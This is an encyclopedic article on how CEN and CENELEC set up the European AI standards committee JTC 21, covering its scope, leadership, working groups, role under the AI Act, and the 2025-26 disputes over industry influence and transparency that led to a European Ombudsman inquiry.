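# The Creation of the European AI Standards Committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

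## How European standards bodies come to write rules that EU law relies on

CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, writes European standards for artificial intelligence. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, founded it in 2021. Its main task today is to draft standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the 2024 law by which the European Union regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. A standard is a technical document, meant for repeated use, that sets out what a product, process or service should be like or how to test it. Standards are voluntary, but EU law attaches a legal benefit to following certain ones, which gives a committee of outside experts a large part in deciding what the AI Act requires in practice.

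### CEN, CENELEC and their Technical Boards

CEN is the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which has governed the relationship between standards bodies and EU law since 2013, recognises only three European standardisation organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC share a management centre and a rulebook, but they remain "two separate legal entities" (CEN-CENELEC, 2017), each with its own statutes and governing bodies.

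Each member country has a national standards body in CEN and a national electrotechnical committee in CENELEC, so a company that wants to shape a European standard normally works through the body in its own country. That body may send up to three delegates to a committee meeting. The 2026 edition of CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations requires the delegates to present a national point of view that takes account of all the interests affected.

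Each organisation has a Technical Board above its committees, with one permanent delegate from every member. The boards create and disband committees, set their titles and scopes, rule on appeals, and accept or refuse requests from the European Commission, the EU's executive. An ordinary technical committee needs at least five members that commit to taking part. The board chooses the national body that runs the committee's secretariat. That body appoints the secretary and nominates the chair. The board then appoints the chair for up to six years, with extensions of up to three years at a time. The chair and secretary have no vote and must set their national viewpoint aside. They still have influence, because the secretary arranges meetings and keeps track of the timetable, and the chair has to find a consensus when members disagree.

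### Law for the aims, standards for the detail

Since 1985 the EU has regulated products under a policy called the New Approach. Legislators set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. A standard can then specify what that system contains and how an organisation shows that it has one.

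EU law relies on *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that one of the three organisations has adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU legislation. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) counted more than 24,000 European standards and put the harmonised share at around a quarter. The rest are written to meet market demand.

The arrangement lets legislators avoid technical questions they are badly placed to settle, and it draws on industry's knowledge of the state of the art. It works best where the open questions are technical, but many of the questions about AI are not. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* pointed out that CEN and CENELEC also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how the design and use of high-risk systems should protect fundamental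 rights.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a formal Commission decision that sets a deadline for the standard and the requirements its content must meet. Before issuing it, the Commission must consult the standards organisations and the "Annex III organisations", the EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. It also puts the draft before a committee of member-state representatives. CEN and CENELEC then have one month to say whether they accept, and as private bodies they may refuse.

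If they accept, the work goes to a technical committee, which divides it among working groups of experts. A convenor leads each group. According to itsstandards.eu's *How we work*, a guide to European standards for transport systems, the convenor judges whether the group has reached consensus before its draft goes to the full committee. Committees must take into account the work of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and can propose an international text for adoption in Europe. Where no international text fits, the committee drafts its own, which people in the field call a homegrown standard. Commission officials may attend as observers. They can explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.

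Once the draft is ready, it goes out to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment, but only through the national members. The members collate the comments, according to *How are standards drafted* by Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms. They also vote on the draft. The committee then works through the results and prepares a final text.

The members then vote formally on that text. Votes are weighted by country, using tables that the internal regulations set for each organisation. The aim is consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. One dissenting country therefore cannot block a standard. Nobody may change the technical content between the formal vote and publication, so the enquiry is the last real chance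 to alter it. A committee can sometimes skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry.

For standards that the Commission has requested there is a further rule. CEN and CENELEC have members outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and in December 2022 EU legislators decided that only national bodies should take the key decisions on requested work. CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied this from July 2023 by reserving the final word for members from the Economic Area. CEN's *Voting policy* shows how. The organisations count each vote twice, once for all members and once for the members from the Economic Area alone:

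| All members | Members from the Economic Area | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approved |
| No | Yes | Approved |
| Yes | No | Pending: the committee discusses it, then the Technical Boards; failing consensus, board members from the Economic Area decide by weighted vote |
| No | No | Rejected |

Members from outside the European Economic Area (EEA) keep their seats and can argue their case, but they can no longer pass a requested standard that EEA members oppose or block one that EEA members support.

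Once a standard is approved, every member must publish it as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so one text replaces what could otherwise be 34 different ones. The members review it within five years. Approval alone does not give the standard any effect in EU law.

The Commission and the standards organisation together assess whether the document matches the Commission's request. The Commission's reviewers, who may be outside consultants or its own staff, use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. They check, among other things, that the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that others can reproduce the tests, and that no passage misinterprets the law or merely repeats it. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference "without delay" in the *Official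 Journal of the European Union*, a step called *citation*. The Journal prints only the reference, and anyone who wants the text has traditionally had to buy it from a national standards body.

A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection, with detailed reasons, if it believes that a harmonised standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard, cite it with restrictions or not cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies, campaign groups and individual citizens cannot lodge these objections.

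The JTC 21 business plan allowed three to five years for a European standard. The Commission puts the average at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The regulation gives the Commission few ways to enforce a deadline other than through funding. It normally pays its drafting grants only if the organisation adopts the standard within the period set in the request.

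### Why a voluntary standard carries weight

Citation of a harmonised standard creates a *presumption of conformity*. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to work out for itself what a broadly worded requirement means and defend its interpretation if an authority disagrees. Most companies prefer the presumption, and the Commission says they seek it for legal certainty.

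The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and it starts only when the standard is cited. Article 40 also extends to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for them. Providers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but this does not give them a presumption of conformity.

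In 2026 the Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislators, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, giving the missing standards as one of their reasons. The postponement is the best evidence that these standards, though voluntary, are more than a convenience.

### Two rulings on what harmonised standards are

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice addressed the awkward question of what status a privately written standard has when it produces legal effects.

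*James Elliott Construction* (October 2016) arose from an Irish dispute over building materials. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though private experts wrote it and nobody has to follow it. The Court can therefore interpret such a standard as it interprets legislation. The judges also relied on the Commission's control over the process, saying that the Commission must subject the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that final drafts comply before it publishes the references.

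How much control this requires is still disputed. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the result matches the legislation. Its strongest power is therefore to refuse to cite a standard, which it can do only at the end, after others have worked on it for years. This is why it sends observers to meetings. The Commission also listed reforms it had made since the ruling, including a new template for requests and moving its citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. The list includes a handbook on standardisation, although the Commission's own footnote dates it to 2015, a year before the ruling.

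The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies, and it had refused. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because these standards form part of EU law through their legal effects, and people must have free access to the law. The decision affects the income of the standards bodies, which sell their standards.

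The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no equivalent claim to drafts, minutes or agendas. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that the drafting must be open too. The Commission's reading fits the reasoning in both judgments, which tie a standard's status to its legal effect. But it also means that, apart from the public enquiry on a draft, the public gains a right to read the rules only when it can no longer influence them.

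These disputes have contributed to a reform. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and the question of access to them among the reasons for it. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. EUbusiness reported that it would write free access into law, set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may fall back on "common specifications", its own technical rules. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. In early December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for stronger representation of small firms. The proposal was still under debate at that point, so the 2012 rules continue to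 apply.

### What a new subject has to go through

A subject with no committee of its own starts further back than the request. Before companies can rely on a harmonised standard for it, the following has to happen:

1. Enough national members agree that Europe needs standards on the subject and commit to working on them.
2. The Technical Boards create a committee, fix its scope, choose a secretariat and appoint a chair.
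3. National bodies send delegates and experts, and the committee forms its working groups.
4. The Commission adopts a standardisation request, and CEN and CENELEC accept it.
5. The committee decides, for each requested topic, whether to adopt an international text or write its own.
6. The draft passes the public enquiry and, unless the committee skips it, the formal vote.
7. The Commission assesses the standard and cites it in the Official Journal.

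CEN and CENELEC can set up a committee in response to a request from the Commission, but they founded JTC 21 about two years before the Commission adopted its first request for AI standards. The AI Act was not yet law when the Commission adopted that request.

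## Deciding to set up a committee and setting its scope, 2018 to 2021

Before setting up a committee for AI, CEN and CENELEC created a Focus Group, a temporary body that studies which standards a field needs but does not write them. The European Commission's rolling plan for ICT standardisation dates the group's establishment to December 2018. *AI and Cybersecurity*, by the group's co-chair (Bezombes, 2021), and *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Ziegler, 2020) both give 2019 as its launch year. Most likely, the two organisations created the group in December 2018 and it started work in the new year.

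### The road map and its argument

The Focus Group finished its road map in September 2020, with contributions from more than 80 experts. The group identified 13 themes for AI standards, took up seven of them and collected 29 use cases. It also used Ziegler's survey of five organisations to see who was already writing AI standards. IEEE, the international engineers' association, had 15 active work items. ISO and IEC together had 14, ETSI had three, ITU-T (the United Nations' telecommunications standards body) had two, and CEN-CENELEC had one. Organisations with a worldwide membership held 31 of the 35 items.

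The Focus Group argued from this that others were writing AI standards for a world market, but nobody was making sure that those standards fitted European values and rights. A temporary group could not fill this gap, so the road map recommended a permanent joint committee modelled on JTC 13, which covers cybersecurity and data protection.

The count of work items is weak evidence of a gap, because it shows which organisations were writing standards but very little about what those standards left out. Only a comparison with European requirements could show whether the 14 ISO/IEC items covered most of what Europe needed or almost none of it. CEN-CENELEC's single item is not clear evidence of neglect either. Ziegler noted that the other four organisations had been active in AI for several years, and CEN and CENELEC often adopt international texts instead of starting rival ones.

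A better argument for a European committee was that only CEN, CENELEC or ETSI can produce a harmonised standard, whoever writes the first draft. If the EU was going to regulate AI, one of the three would need people who could judge whether an international text satisfied the new law, and write something else if it did not. Regulation was already a real possibility in February 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document that discussed new legal requirements for high-risk uses.

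### Lighter alternatives to a committee

CEN and CENELEC could have left the work to SC 42, the international AI committee of ISO and IEC. Its scope, as Diab (2019) presented it, covers AI standardisation in general and includes guidance for other ISO and IEC committees. Diab described an approach that went beyond traditional interoperability and included application areas from medicine to finance. For a company that sells worldwide, one international standard is cheaper to follow than an international and a European one. Europe's experts could also already take part in SC 42 through their national bodies.

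CENELEC routinely handles this option through a reporting secretariat, in which one national committee monitors an international group on behalf of the rest. According to CEN-CENELEC's *BT Newsletter* (2021), its Technical Board set up five of these in late 2021, including ones for smart manufacturing and smart energy. A reporting secretariat takes few resources and duplicates no work. But it only follows what others write, and SC 42 is not obliged to fit its texts to EU law or meet a Commission deadline.

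CEN and CENELEC could also have limited themselves to coordination. They already had a coordination group for electric mobility, which in 2021 was due to help decide which technical bodies should take on a Commission request about batteries. There was a case for treating AI the same way, because AI is used in nearly every sector, and the committees for those sectors know their own products far better than a general AI committee would. The business plan for JTC 21 names 19 other committees and groups that might need its guidance, including those for railways, health informatics and space.

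A coordination group produces no texts of its own, so someone else still has to write the definitions and methods that all sectors share. Without a common source, each committee would probably write its own. The business plan warns that documents from different sources may conflict because organisations do not share the same basic AI terminology.

A full committee required the most work of the three options. Bezombes expected "many cross-participations" with SC 42, meaning that many of the same specialists would work on both committees. But a full committee was the only option that gave CEN and CENELEC a body able to draft standards. The choice was reasonable at the time given the White Paper, and it looks sound in hindsight because the Commission proposed the AI Act within weeks of the announcement.

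JTC 13 was a model for such a committee. It adopts international cybersecurity standards where they suit Europe and writes its own where they don't. This was becoming the usual approach at CEN-CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies* describes something similar at JTC 19, the blockchain committee, which took over from a Focus Group. JTC 19 adopts international standards, keeps in close contact with the matching ISO committee and concentrates its own work on European law and policy. This approach rests on the assumption that international committees will supply most of the material and Europe only has to fill in the rest. It was far from obvious that this would hold for AI, where the supposed gap concerned values and rights.

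### Adopting international standards, writing new ones, and the place of ETSI

In early 2021 the Focus Group's leadership expected the future committee to adopt far more standards than it wrote. Bezombes told a cybersecurity audience that the committee would endorse most SC 42 standards, which would form the basis of European ones. He said European initiatives were possible on safety, ethics and sovereignty, and listed security with a question mark.

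The business plan of March 2022 made this a working rule. JTC 21 would first look for documents that ISO, IEC and others had published or were developing, and would write homegrown standards only where no other organisation was doing so and Europe had specific needs. It would mirror international work "whenever meaningfully possible". The plan opens by presenting JTC 21 as a way for CEN and CENELEC to support SC 42, which is odd given the Focus Group's complaint that the international bodies had left a gap.

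Adoption saves drafting time, keeps European companies in line with their export markets and uses work that European experts have already done. Time was a particular worry by 2022. According to the plan, the draft AI Act implied having standards ready by the end of 2024. At the plan's pace of three to five years per standard, a standard begun when the plan was published, on 16 March 2022, would have been ready in March 2025 at the earliest. The plan suggested fast-track documents such as workshop agreements, which take 12 to 18 months. But a workshop agreement is not a European standard, so it cannot become a harmonised standard.

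The content of the law favoured writing new standards. An international text does not have to follow the EU's definitions or protect the rights in the EU Charter, and the plan listed EU values, the AI proposal and related laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation as European "specificities" that could require separate standards. This argument largely prevailed. Later CEN-CENELEC slides on JTC 21's work give three examples of homegrown standards in support of the AI Act, all on subjects central to it: a trustworthiness framework, risk management, and data governance and quality. The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, did not meet the Act's needs. The founders correctly judged that Europe would need its own committee but badly underestimated how much it would have to write.

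By Ziegler's count, ETSI was the most active of the three European organisations in AI, with three active items to CEN-CENELEC's one. Including it as a full partner would have put all three behind a single programme and reduced the risk of competing texts. The organisations had a procedure for joint technical bodies of this kind, called Mode 5, but the bodies using it had found "several shortcomings", according to CEN-CENELEC, so the Technical Boards endorsed a revised version in December 2021. A shared committee also has to reconcile two ways of taking decisions, because ETSI has companies as direct members while CEN and CENELEC work through national delegations.

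Bezombes wrote only that the Focus Group was "considering strong interactions with ETSI", and JTC 21 became a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, without ETSI. No public document gives the reason. The difficulties with Mode 5 make the choice understandable, but it meant that cooperation with ETSI on subjects such as AI security had to be arranged case by case.

### From "AI and data" to the scope of JTC 21

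The Technical Boards gave JTC 21 a scope that differed from the Focus Group's proposal. The table compares the two, using the wording of the scope published by DIN, the German standards body.

| Clause | The Focus Group's plan | The scope JTC 21 received |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "AI and data" | AI "and related use of data" |
| Other committees | Not mentioned in Bezombes's slides | "provide guidance to other technical committees concerned with Artificial Intelligence" |
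| International standards | Endorse most SC 42 standards as the basis for European ones | "consider the adoption of relevant international standards", with SC 42 as an example |
| European purpose | Fill a gap on European values and rights | Meet European market and societal needs and underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values" |

The change of subject narrowed the committee's scope. A committee for "AI and data" could have written standards on data formats or data sharing that had nothing to do with AI, whereas JTC 21 can deal with data only in connection with AI. CEN-CENELEC's own wording varies, as the founding announcement and the business plan refer to "related data" and omit the word "use". The boards have not explained the narrower scope, though an obvious motive would be to avoid overlap with JTC 13, which already had data protection in its title.

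The guidance clause closely resembles the one in SC 42's scope, so JTC 21 became SC 42's European counterpart in this respect too. But the clause gives JTC 21 little power over other committees. If the medical or railway committee ignores its advice, JTC 21 can only take the matter up with that committee or with the Technical Boards. The boards can give a specialist committee much more power. Under a CEN rule, for example, other committees should include structural design rules in their standards only with the agreement of the committee for the Eurocodes, the European building design standards. JTC 21 has no equivalent power over AI rules in other committees' standards.

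The boards chose a looser commitment to international standards than the one Bezombes had described. JTC 21 must consider adopting them, but its scope contains no presumption that it will. This proved useful because the committee could later move towards homegrown standards without asking for a new scope. The scope does not mention ETSI by name but includes it under "other relevant organisations".

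The clause on European purpose keeps the core of the Focus Group's argument and mentions values and principles, but it leaves out rights. This omission probably had little practical effect, since the business plan restored fundamental rights as one of the reasons for writing European standards. The clause also does not mention high-risk systems or the AI Act, because the boards settled the committee's purpose before the Commission published its proposal for the Act. Its reference to "EU legislation" was broad enough to cover any law that followed.

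### The decision, the announcement and the start of work

Three different events compete for the title of JTC 21's founding, and accounts of the committee often merge them.

The reference and date of the Technical Boards' decision to create JTC 21 are not public. Both boards had to approve the committee because it belongs to both CEN and CENELEC. They number and date their decisions, and their newsletter publishes the references even for small matters, such as a change to the form for proposing new work (decision CEN/BT 22/2021 and CLC/BT D169/003, applicable from 20 October 2021). Other evidence suggests that the boards approved JTC 21 in the first two months of 2021. CEN-CENELEC's blockchain page, which also covers AI, says that JTC 21 came into being "at the beginning of 2021", and Bezombes was still referring to a "future" committee in slides from that year.

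CEN-CENELEC announced the committee on 3 March 2021 in *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence*. It named Danish Standards as the secretariat and summarised the scope. The committee started its activities on 1 June 2021, according to the European Commission.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April, after CEN and CENELEC had announced the committee but before it started work. They therefore founded the committee without knowing the proposed text, but its members had it from their first day. By March 2022 the members were discussing with the Commission which standards the law would need.

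### Which document led to the committee

In its founding announcement, CEN-CENELEC based the new committee on the recommendations in two documents, its own June 2020 reply to the White Paper and the German standardisation roadmap for AI. The announcement did not mention the Focus Group's road map, although the usual account is that CEN and CENELEC created the committee on that road map's recommendation.

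Seven weeks later, on the day of the AI Act proposal, CEN-CENELEC said in *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee's experts would carry out the recommendations of the White Paper reply and the Focus Group's road map. It no longer credited the German document. The two notices share a long sentence about the committee's tasks almost word for word, so whoever prepared the April text probably had the March one at hand and changed the credits on purpose. A later CEN-CENELEC page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists both the reply and the Focus Group's road map as the basis for the committee.

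The White Paper reply is the only document that appears every time. It came three months before the road map, while the Focus Group was still working, and it tied CEN and CENELEC's plans for AI standards to future regulation. The road map was a report by a temporary group of experts, whereas the reply was the position of CEN and CENELEC themselves, addressed to the European Commission, which would propose the law.

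The German roadmap brought national backing. DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* describes about a year of work by some 300 experts, more than three times the number behind the European road map. They covered seven topics, made five central recommendations and handed the result to the German government on 30 November 2020. DIN produced the roadmap with DKE, the German electrotechnical committee, and together they represent Germany in CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's newsletter *On the Spot* (2021) brought the roadmap to the other members' attention on 20 January, at about the time the boards were deciding. The roadmap could therefore plausibly have influenced the vote, though its direct audience was the German government.

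The Focus Group's road map supplied the detailed proposal, including the argument that there was a gap, the model of JTC 13 and a draft scope. Bezombes, writing before the committee had begun work, described the Focus Group as already "transitioning" into it. He had an interest in presenting it that way, but the committee did build on the Focus Group's work. JTC 21's business plan cites the road map as a basis for its objectives and first working groups, but does not cite the White Paper reply or the German roadmap.

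The usual account is therefore right about where the design came from, but it oversimplifies why the boards acted. By early 2021 the boards had an expert proposal, a public position of their own to act on, and pressure from a large member country. The text of their decision might show which of these mattered most, but only the notices are public, and CEN-CENELEC changed its explanation between March and April.

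## Staffing the committee: leadership, membership and who is heard

### The secretariat, the chair and the vice-chair

Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat, was the committee's secretary in the early period and signed the March 2022 business plan on the members' behalf. Sebastian Hallensleben, from the German electrotechnical association VDE, chaired the committee, and Patrick Bezombes became vice-chair after co-chairing the Focus Group. Bezombes already knew the road map and the people who wrote it. This continuity may also have made it harder for the committee to drop the Focus Group's assumptions, especially the expectation that SC 42 would supply most of the texts.

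It is hard to confirm who holds these posts today. CEN-CENELEC's page on the committee lists no officers or convenors and names only a project manager, Yannis Chourmouziadis. If the boards appointed Hallensleben in 2021 for the full six years the rules allow, his term would run into 2027.

### From the 2022 plan to five working groups

The business plan sorted future work into three blocks but did not list any standards. Foundational standards would cover shared concepts, such as levels of autonomy. Engineering would cover many technical requirements, from accuracy and bias to "green AI". Conformity assessment would deal with systems already in use, including how to monitor and audit them. Ethical and societal aspects applied to all three.

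A detailed work programme was to follow, listing each item's document type, responsible group, target date and any Commission request behind it. It would also specify whether the committee would adopt an existing text, write its own or hand the work to ISO under the Vienna Agreement, which governs how CEN and ISO share projects.

CEN-CENELEC's plan gave much less detail on staffing. The members recommended "a resource-based plan" for keeping up links with the other committees that deal with AI, but they did not estimate how many experts JTC 21 itself would need or say who would pay for their time. This was a serious omission given the committee's tight timetable.

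The plan left the titles and scopes of the working groups open. The committee now has five:

| Working group | Main work |
|---|---|
| Strategic Advisory Group (Working Group 1) | Overall strategy and questions that affect every group, including inclusiveness and technical coherence |
| Operational aspects (Working Group 2) | Risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| Engineering aspects | Technical design and development |
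| Foundational and societal aspects | Ethical and societal effects of AI |
| Cybersecurity for AI systems | Secure deployment |

The working groups follow the framework only loosely. Cybersecurity has its own group, although the framework listed "security" as just one item under engineering. Risk management moved from engineering to Working Group 2, where it joined conformity assessment, so that group drafts several of the most important standards for the AI Act. Ethics, which was supposed to be part of all the work, shares a group with the foundational standards.

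This division matters for organisations with few experts. The AI Act requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights as part of risk management, so anyone who wants to influence how a standard treats those rights has to follow Working Group 2 as well as the group with "societal" in its name. They probably also have to follow the engineering group, because bias is both a technical and a social subject.

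### Who can join and who can vote

To join JTC 21, a person applies through their country's national standards body or electrotechnical committee. European organisations that want to take part contact CEN-CENELEC's project manager, as do international organisations that want a liaison (a formal link to the committee without a vote). CEN-CENELEC puts the current membership at over 300 experts from more than 20 countries.

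Most of these people have no vote, because national delegations cast the votes. A company with four employees in the working groups therefore has no more formal votes than a charity with one. Experts help shape the text by proposing wording, answering objections and attending the meetings at which a convenor decides whether the group agrees. They can also try to persuade their national body before it votes. A company with offices in several countries can do this in each of them, but few charities can.

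The Commission does not vote either. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that seven of its officials had observer status in JTC 21. Five work in the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is applied, and they attend plenary, working group and task group meetings. The other two, who are less active, deal with cybersecurity and with the coordination of digital standards. The Commission has more influence than its lack of a vote suggests, because its observers can say in advance what it will refuse to cite.

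### The Annex III organisations and the Inclusiveness task group

All four Annex III organisations follow the committee's work without a vote, but some are much more active than others. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and set up its own task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is active in several groups. ECOS, the environmental organisation, mostly monitors the work. Other civil society groups also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias.

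Small Business Standards (SBS) holds the most powerful position of the four. As convenor of Working Group 2, it leads the discussions on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It also judges when a draft is ready for the full committee. The appointment shows that an organisation without a vote can have more influence over a standard than many that have one. It is weaker evidence that civil society is well placed, because SBS represents small businesses. In the business plan, the members recorded small firms' complaints that AI standards might hold back innovation and be impossible to act on, and promised to develop criteria for judging whether a firm with few resources could use a standard.

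Money limits what these organisations can do. According to the European Commission, EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, while SBS received €1.65 million in grants for specific projects. These sums cover all their standards work, which includes many subjects besides AI. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the organisations' costs, but accepts that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hold them back.

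The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, had reached a harsher conclusion in a March 2023 paper. Most of the experts it consulted called the barriers to meaningful civil society participation prohibitive, citing the time required, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. The paper predates most of the drafting for the AI Act, so it is better evidence of the conditions civil society groups faced at the start than of how the committee works today.

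JTC 21 had already begun to respond by creating a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, on the initiative of SBS and ETUC. The group started in Working Group 2 and later moved to Working Group 1 because its subject concerned the whole committee. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the beginning, and someone from ANEC has since become co-chair. It meets monthly, and Commission officials and a few industry representatives regularly take part.

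Its most visible product is a newsletter on AI standards work in Europe and at ISO and IEC. The thirteenth edition, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), appeared in February. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that the newsletter had about 500 subscribers and that their efforts to inform the public about AI standards went beyond what was customary. That claim is fair, but the newsletter cannot report what the drafts contain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the December edition, states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

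### Does industry dominate the committee?

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society accounted for 9%, or about 13 people. Four American companies combined had about as many representatives, with four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

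The committee's own figures, however, show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission's summary for the Ombudsman. The figures come from a questionnaire that the Inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025, which asked about nationality, gender and the interests that people represented.

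Both figures have weaknesses. The first count covers 143 people, fewer than half of the 300 or more experts CEN-CENELEC now reports, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to membership growth. The committee's online list gives only the national body that appointed each person, so anyone counting employers has to find them elsewhere and will sometimes get them wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in the result.

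The questionnaire relied on self-reporting by the experts. The Commission gave neither the number of replies nor the response rate, yet it presented the result as a description of the whole committee. People who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer questions from a group devoted to it, which would inflate civil society's share. The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where outsiders cannot check them.

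The two results may not conflict, because they depend heavily on how consultants are classified. Without consultants, companies account for 54 of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, or 38%. If consultants tended to tick "independent" in the questionnaire, counting them the same way in the campaign group's data would put 62% of the members outside industry, which is also "more than half". A consultant's independence depends on who their clients are, which the committee does not publish.

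The campaign group's count is the better evidence of the two because it at least comes with a sample size and a breakdown. It supports the claim that large companies have a strong presence and civil society a small one, but it does not establish that companies hold a majority.

A headcount does not measure influence either. A full-time standards specialist at a large company can read every draft and attend every call, while a volunteer may manage one meeting a month, yet each counts as one expert. The make-up of the whole committee is also a poor guide to that of the small drafting group that took on several delayed texts in October 2025.

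The Commission's main answer to the charge was that industry should be heavily represented, because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and companies will be the main users of the standards. This is convincing on subjects such as logging or robustness testing, where the people who build the systems know most about what works, but much less so on how much risk to a person's rights is acceptable. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and their employers have a stake in the answer. The Commission seems to accept part of this, since it has repeatedly urged national authorities to send people and has funded projects to help civil society and small firms take part.

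### The complaint about transparency

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of experts and their employers, though one would settle much of this dispute. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Every meeting begins with their code of conduct, which also forbids participants to reveal without consent who said something, or that person's affiliation, unless the information is in the official minutes, which are not public.

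Such rules may make people more willing to concede a point, because a rival or an employer cannot quote them afterwards. They also help protect sales of the finished texts, which partly fund CEN and CENELEC. Neither reason does much to justify withholding a list of who takes part.

Corporate Europe Observatory first raised its concerns with the Commission in December 2024. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards organisations and part of the code of conduct. They met a week later. In May the group used the EU law on public access to documents to request the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

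The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August, saying that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. The statement about affiliations is credible because the online platform does not record employers. However, the Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office unit, and a few elsewhere, could open JTC 21's folders on that platform. It could therefore consult committee documents, although by its own account it did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of the refusal but did not, so the distinction between having access to documents and holding them was not tested.

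The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The European Ombudsman sent the Commission 13 questions about its oversight of the work, the transparency of the process and the range of people taking part. The complainant wanted four changes:

- The Commission should publish the experts' affiliations.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
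- The minutes and working documents of the committee and its groups should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests represented.

As a model the group proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy.

The Commission rejected that model in its reply of 12 February 2026. Members of an expert group must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and a similar rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. The objection is sound but applies to only one part of the proposal, because CEN and CENELEC could publish affiliations without excluding anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce the organisations' sales.

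The Commission took a firmer line on minutes and drafts. It read the Court's ruling on public access narrowly and argued that it had to refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho welcomed the detail of the Commission's reply but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness while standards were being prepared.

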